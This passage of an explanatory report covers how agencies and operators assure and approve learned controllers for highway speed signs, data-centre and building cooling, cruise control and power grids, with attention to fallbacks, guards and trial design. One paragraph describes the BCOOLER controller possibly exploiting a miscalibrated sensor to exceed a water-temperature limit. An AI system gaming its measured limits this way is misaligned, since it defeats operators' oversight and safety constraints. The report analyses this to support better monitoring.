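Engineers could avoid the problem by making the safety claim for the simple code around the network. The mask and the guards are short enough to check with conventional methods, and engineers could add a rule that posts 30 mph wherever the measured speed is below 30. The network would then choose only among the options the rules allow. This approach would ensure that the signs are legal, but not that they give early warnings, which are the main reason for using a learned policy. If fixed rules could also provide those warnings, the agency might not need the network.

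### Newer standards for AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, tries to close this gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for it.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is enough.

In the report, the evidence an AI system needs also depends on what the system does. AI that makes decisions within a safety function needs the strongest evidence, while AI outside the function needs less, particularly if engineers can show that it can't interfere with the function.

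The I-24 policy is probably in Class II, because it is small enough for the exhaustive checks described earlier. Its role depends on how the agency defines the safety function. If the function is to limit drops in posted speed between signs to 10 mph, the mask performs it and the network plays no part. If the function is to warn drivers before they reach a queue, the network is central. An agency could make its task much easier by choosing the first definition, so a reviewer should check that choice before looking at any test results.

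A technical report gives guidance but no requirements to certify against. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI inside road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to signs above the road.

### An assurance case for Interstate 24

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with a test, an analysis or a record. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York in England, has six stages for building an assurance case for machine learning.

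York's researchers first wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and published a version for reinforcement learning in 2025. For I-24, the data stage has to cover the simulator as well as the recorded traffic. The main claim could be that the policy and its fixed rules are acceptably safe for setting limits on these 17 miles. This is a sketch of the case, based mostly on what Zhang and colleagues have published:

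| Stage and claim | Public evidence | Missing from the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope: the intended use is clear | 67 gantries, five limits, a described control cycle | Conditions in which the policy must not run |
| 2. Requirements: they cover the hazards | Four fixed rules for the signs | A maximum rate of missed or late warnings |
| 3. Data: training represents the road | Simulated copy of I-24, comparison with ten real days | Calibrated drivers, a number for the remaining gap |
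| 4. Learning: the chosen network is suitable | Training method, reward, three random seeds | Which releases contained a retrained network |
| 5. Verification: it meets the requirements | Three simulated scenarios, 15 mornings on the road | A check of all inputs, a search for failures, tests on ice |
| 6. Deployment: it stays safe in operation | Guards, a month of open-loop running, final software check | Acceptance checklist, behaviour after a lost connection, outage hours |

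The state may hold some of the missing items without having published them, but outsiders can't check them.

The gap in stage 2 is the most serious because later stages depend on it. On the seven gantries tested, the policy's 88.6% rate of successful warnings would meet a requirement of 85% but not one of 95%. Without a requirement, that rate can show that the controller did better than the old rule, but not that it is safe enough.

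AMLAS also calls for verification data that the developers didn't have during training. The June 2024 camera recordings meet that condition if nobody used them to adjust the policy. But the developers chose the measure and scored the test themselves, so an outside team should repeat it.

An assurance case can look thorough and still be wrong, because the people who prepare it choose which evidence to include. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. A good assurance case for I-24 would therefore also list the evidence against each claim, such as the longer rush-hour delays and the guards' frequent corrections at peak times.

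### Is "at least as safe as before" enough?

An agency can avoid choosing an absolute target by requiring the new system to be at least as safe as the old one. European rail engineers call this principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). England's national road operator used a similar objective for smart motorways, which have variable limits and in many places use the hard shoulder as a traffic lane. The objective was that casualties would be no higher than before the conversion and that no group of road users would be disproportionately worse off.

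The argument is appealing because it doesn't require a new system to be perfect when the old one has faults too. EU rail rules allow comparison with a reference system only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and has similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. The old rule on I-24 meets most of these conditions, since it used the same signs on the same road. But it ran the signs for less than nine months, its engineers changed it several times, and no study had shown that it was safe enough. Being as safe as the old rule is therefore a weak guarantee.

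A good overall result can also hide a new danger. The British government concluded in 2020 that smart motorways were in most ways as safe as conventional ones or safer, but that where the hard shoulder had become a traffic lane, drivers who broke down were more likely to be hit in a live lane. In 2023 the government cancelled plans for new smart motorways, citing cost and a lack of public confidence.

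Rare failures are harder still, because a trial may never show them. In this invented example, a learned policy prevents some ordinary crashes but has a fault that injures 80 people once every ten years on average:

| People injured per year | Old rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queues | 50 | 45 |
| Rare fault | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 53 |

The policy is worse overall, but a two-year trial has an 82% chance (e^(−2/10)) of ending without the fault appearing. In that case, the evaluators would see 45 injuries a year instead of 50 and conclude that the policy is 10% safer.

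Rejecting every system that might have a rare fault would also lead to avoidable deaths. The policy in the example prevents five injuries a year in ordinary traffic, so it is safer overall if the fault appears less than once every 16 years (80 injuries / 5 per year). Confirming that the fault is this rare just by waiting would take about 48 years without a failure.

Agencies can improve the comparison by making it separately for each hazard, such as ordinary queues, crashes, ice and failed sensors. If the old system couldn't have had a particular failure, the agency has no baseline for it and needs an absolute limit or a guard that keeps the damage small. On I-24, the evidence is strongest for ordinary morning queues in June, where the policy clearly gave more warnings than the rule.

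The baseline also has to stay fixed, because small changes between software releases can add up. If each of 16 releases were 1% worse than the last, a change too small for a test to detect, the controller would end up 17% worse (1.01¹⁶ = 1.17). Comparing each release with the original rule would catch this, which the agency can do as long as it keeps the rule running in open loop.

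## How do operators of other critical infrastructure approve learned controllers?

Operators of data centres and commercial buildings have approved learned controllers by limiting what they can change and keeping the old rules as a backup. Researchers did much the same in 2022, when they put learned cruise control into about 100 cars on I-24. On power grids, learned controllers have mostly run in simulators or made recommendations, partly because a grid can collapse in seconds, whereas a mistake in a cooling plant takes longer to do harm.

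### Google's data centres: advice first, then control

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. Google (2016) announced a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling.

Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators learned from the software's advice, for instance to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that following it took too much effort. Google therefore let the software control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict the energy use of many possible actions, and the software picks the action with the lowest predicted use that meets the safety constraints.

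Several mechanisms can stop a bad choice:

- The software discards actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against limits that the operators wrote.
- The data centre's local control system checks the action again, against its own limits.
- If the AI violates a constraint anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
- Operators can return to the old rules at any time.

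The AI runs in the cloud and the rules run on site, so a lost connection need not leave the cooling without a controller.

Google also kept the AI within a narrow range of settings at first and accepted smaller savings. This is a staged release too, but each stage widens the permitted settings instead of adding equipment. A similar first step on I-24 would have been to keep the policy's speed limits within 10 mph of the old rule's.

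Cooling efficiency was 12% better than past performance when direct control launched and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growing amount of data. But these figures are averages over the previous twelve months, and the period included a winter, when one operator thought the AI did especially well. The seasons may therefore explain part of the rise, and a comparison with past performance can't separate their effect from that of the added data.

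There is some doubt about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as unconfirmed, because the public sources could also describe ordinary predictive control. However, DeepMind researchers later called their reinforcement learning algorithm for buildings "similar" to the one in the data centres. The distinction matters little for approval, since neural networks guide the choice of settings either way.

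### Two buildings that changed controllers every day

The later trials had a much better design. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a controller called BCOOLER, run with Trane, a supplier of building controls. The tests took place at a university cooling plant and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER sent up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Fixed rules decided how many chillers (the machines that cool the water) to run, because switching them too often was not allowed and BCOOLER's neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

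Engineers and building managers wrote 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the results, such as the temperature of the water. Software can enforce limits on settings exactly, as the mask does on I-24, but it can only predict results. BCOOLER used ten neural networks for this. For an upper limit, it rejected a setting if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit

Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.5°F on average. If the standard deviation of their predictions is 0.3°F, the average plus the standard deviation is 44.8°F, and the setting passes. If the networks disagree more and the standard deviation is 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F, and BCOOLER rejects the setting.

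BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at the university and 13% less at the complex, and it met the limits on results about as often. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings were not measured against a neglected baseline.

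This is close to the trial suggested earlier for I-24, and three months can be enough because energy use is measurable every day. With about 45 days under each controller, the formula used earlier for travel times shows how much comparable days may vary if the trial is to detect a 9% difference:

9% × √(45 / (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²)) ≈ 15%

For a 10% difference in crashes on I-24, the same kind of calculation gave sixteen years.

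The rules ran each building by default. BCOOLER got control only after an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted setting. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and it then stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

### A controller that learns on the job

BCOOLER kept learning while in control, which the I-24 policy probably does not do. The team had no accurate simulator, so it retrained the networks every day on data from the building. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 of the 288 in a day, BCOOLER deliberately tried a setting that looked promising but uncertain. A poor choice wasted some electricity or made the water a little too warm.

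The building managers therefore accepted a procedure rather than a single fixed network. The savings of 9% and 13% are averages over many versions of the network. Engineers also fixed software during the trials.

Choosing a test for new versions was difficult. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the early networks learned to ignore the settings and predict the results from the other readings. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing a setting. The team then wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, switching from two chillers to one should reduce energy use when the cooling load is 200 tons (about 700 kW) but increase it when the load is 800 tons. The average score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

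BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a badly calibrated sensor. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which had a limit of 45°F, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the main sensor is accurate. If the main sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is actually at 47°F, above the limit, and the controller has learned to exploit the error. Operators need an independent measurement to detect this, such as the cameras that revealed missed warnings on I-24.

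BCOOLER's savings over a whole year are uncertain. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, and the published breakdown for one site covers only July 19 to November 1, 2021. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting deployment.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

From November 14 to 18, 2022, four universities tested learned cruise control on I-24 in coordination with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation. The aims were to save fuel and ease traffic, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*.

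The network never touched the brakes. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, explain that it changed only two settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap. The factory system still kept the distance to the car ahead. Fixed rules limited the speed setting in two steps:

1. It had to be at most 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second.
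2. It then had to be between 20 and 73 mph.

As with the guards for the speed limits, a later correction can undo an earlier one. At 10 mph, step 1 caps the setting at 15, but step 2 raises it to 20. This was probably harmless, because the factory system doesn't drive into the car ahead to reach its set speed.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes how the team chose the controller. They simulated 12 candidates, five of them learned, and compared them with human drivers in three kinds of traffic. A good controller should save fuel in stop-and-go waves, let more cars through a bottleneck and make nothing worse on an open road. One learned controller improved fuel economy in waves by up to 23%, but it slowed free-flowing traffic by 27.5%. The team therefore used it only below 60 mph and used a second network at higher speeds.

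On the road, most of the fleet ran one version each day while a few cars tried out changes for the next:

| Day | Main fleet | Small test group | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 cars on factory cruise control | 5 cars | Slow response, missing target speeds, a setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | 8 cars | None listed |
| Wednesday | More than 80 cars on learned control | 10 cars | Server offline for about 10 minutes, some eastbound locations taken for westbound |
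| Thursday | More than 80 cars on learned control | 10 cars | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 cars on learned control | None | None listed |

The speed limit policy never had such a small first group on the road, but its releases got about a month of open-loop testing, whereas the cars' software could change overnight. The team could accept overnight changes because every car had a trained driver and a factory system that worked without the network. Off the highway, the cars went back to standard cruise control.

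Drivers had the controller on 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers feeling more comfortable and to more reliable communication of traffic data. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the server trouble that Jang and colleagues list for Thursday.

The effect on traffic remains uncertain. Lee and colleagues describe a wave that weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and weakened again behind several cars with active ones. But drivers may have switched the controller off exactly where traffic was difficult. Jang and colleagues call their results preliminary. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured smoother traffic from a single car in the same experiment, but that car ran a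 hand-designed controller. The baseline, one day with factory cruise control, is also too short.

### Power grids: good simulators, little live control

RTE, the operator of France's high-voltage grid, has run public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. The contestants' programs manage a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mainly by changing how lines connect inside substations, which redirects power. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its load moves to other lines. A blackout ends the run. The organisers compare each program with the other entries and with doing nothing. One edition in 2021 also scored whether a program warned a human operator before problems arose.

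There seems to be no public record of such a program switching lines on RTE's live grid by itself. In China, researchers installed a learned prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu province's grid company, where it received new data every five minutes and calculated voltage settings. The published tests used snapshots of the real grid, so they resemble I-24's open-loop test more than its live operation.

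One reason for caution is that a bad switching action can look fine. Suppose three identical lines share a load of 180 MW and each can carry 100 MW:

| Lines in service | Load per line | Load per line if a storm cuts one more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 MW | 90 MW |
| 2 | 90 MW | 180 MW, an overload |

If a controller disconnects one power line, every reading can stay normal until a storm takes out another. Grid operators therefore require the grid to keep running after losing any single line or power station.

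Before each switching action, a computer can check whether it would overload a line, since physics determines how power divides between lines. A fixed check around a learned grid controller could therefore guarantee more than the I-24 guards do, at least against overloads. Voltage collapse is harder to predict because it depends on how generators and other equipment respond within seconds. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power too quickly for any operator to step in.

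Switching equipment off isn't always safe either. Protective equipment disconnects an overloaded power line to save it from damage, but this can overload other lines. In some chemical plants, a reaction may keep producing heat after the controls stop, while other plants can shut down safely at a cost. The particular process therefore matters more than the industry. In 2022, for example, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column for 35 days.

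### How much evidence is enough?

| System | Time from error to harm | What can take over | Can controllers alternate? | Who reacts to the controller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | Seconds to minutes, through drivers | Old rule, drivers' own judgement | Yes, by day | All drivers |
| Cooling | Usually minutes or more | On-site rules | Yes, by day | Mainly operators |
| Cruise control | About a second | Factory system, driver | Yes, with the whole fleet by day | The driver and surrounding traffic |
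| Grid switching | Seconds once a collapse starts | Previous connections, if there is time | For energy losses, but not for blackouts | Mainly operators |
| Chemical process | Seconds to hours | Conventional control, or a shutdown if that is safe | Often, for quality and energy use | Mainly operators |

**Speed and fallback** belong together, because a fallback helps only if

time to notice the error + time to switch + time to recover < time until harm

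At 70 mph, a driver covers the half mile between two gantries in 26 seconds. If an operator takes a minute to spot a wrong limit, the drivers who have already passed it have had to rely on their own eyes. A car following another at 70 mph with a 1.2-second gap is only about 120 feet behind it, so its fallback has to be inside the car.

A good fallback greatly reduces the testing the controller needs. Suppose an operator will accept one harmful failure in 10,000 hours (an invented target). With no fallback, the 3/N formula requires 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, of testing without a failure. If a fallback catches nine failures in ten, about four months without a controller failure is enough.

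The operator then has to test the fallback, but can do this by causing failures on purpose. If the fallback catches all 30 of 30 realistic failures, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/30, or 10%. Relying on two such bounds together gives slightly less than 95% confidence. The calculation is invalid if one fault can disable both the controller and its fallback, such as the failure of a shared sensor.

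A cooling plant can run those 30 tests in a few weeks. Engineers could test a switch to the old rule on I-24 in the same way, but they should not post 70 mph over a standing queue 30 times to test drivers' reactions, because that could cause crashes.

Alternating between two controllers works when the outcome can be measured every day and one controller's effects don't carry over into the other's turn. Energy use meets both conditions. Cars are harder because a car with learned control changes the traffic around cars without it, so the whole fleet has to switch together. Blackouts are so rare that alternation would provide almost no evidence about them.

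Tests without people can't fully show how drivers will respond to a speed limit controller. Drivers may lose trust in it and change their behavior, whereas old data about a chiller stay useful until the equipment changes. According to He and colleagues, studies of speed limits have paid little attention to the new jams that lower limits can cause, although such jams appeared in the Dutch A12 trial. A small live trial therefore matters more on a road than in a cooling plant.

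### What carries over from the highway?

Three practices carry over to all of these systems: testing open-loop on live data, setting fixed limits on what the controller can do, and running the old controller alongside the new one. The old controller gives engineers a comparison and can provide a fallback. Independent sensors are just as important elsewhere, as BCOOLER's 47°F setting shows.

The one-day switch of all 67 gantries isn't a good model for a power grid, because electricity customers can't ignore a bad control action the way drivers can ignore a bad sign. A grid operator would do better to follow Google's sequence, in which the system first gave advice and then directly controlled a few actions. Each action should pass a calculation of what happens if another line fails, and the operator should be able to reverse it before equipment overheats.

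The before-and-after comparison used in crash studies works for other infrastructure only where harm happens often enough to measure a change. A national grid may go decades without a major blackout, so its operator has to rely on simulated faults and on counts of near misses, such as times when one more failure would have caused an overload.
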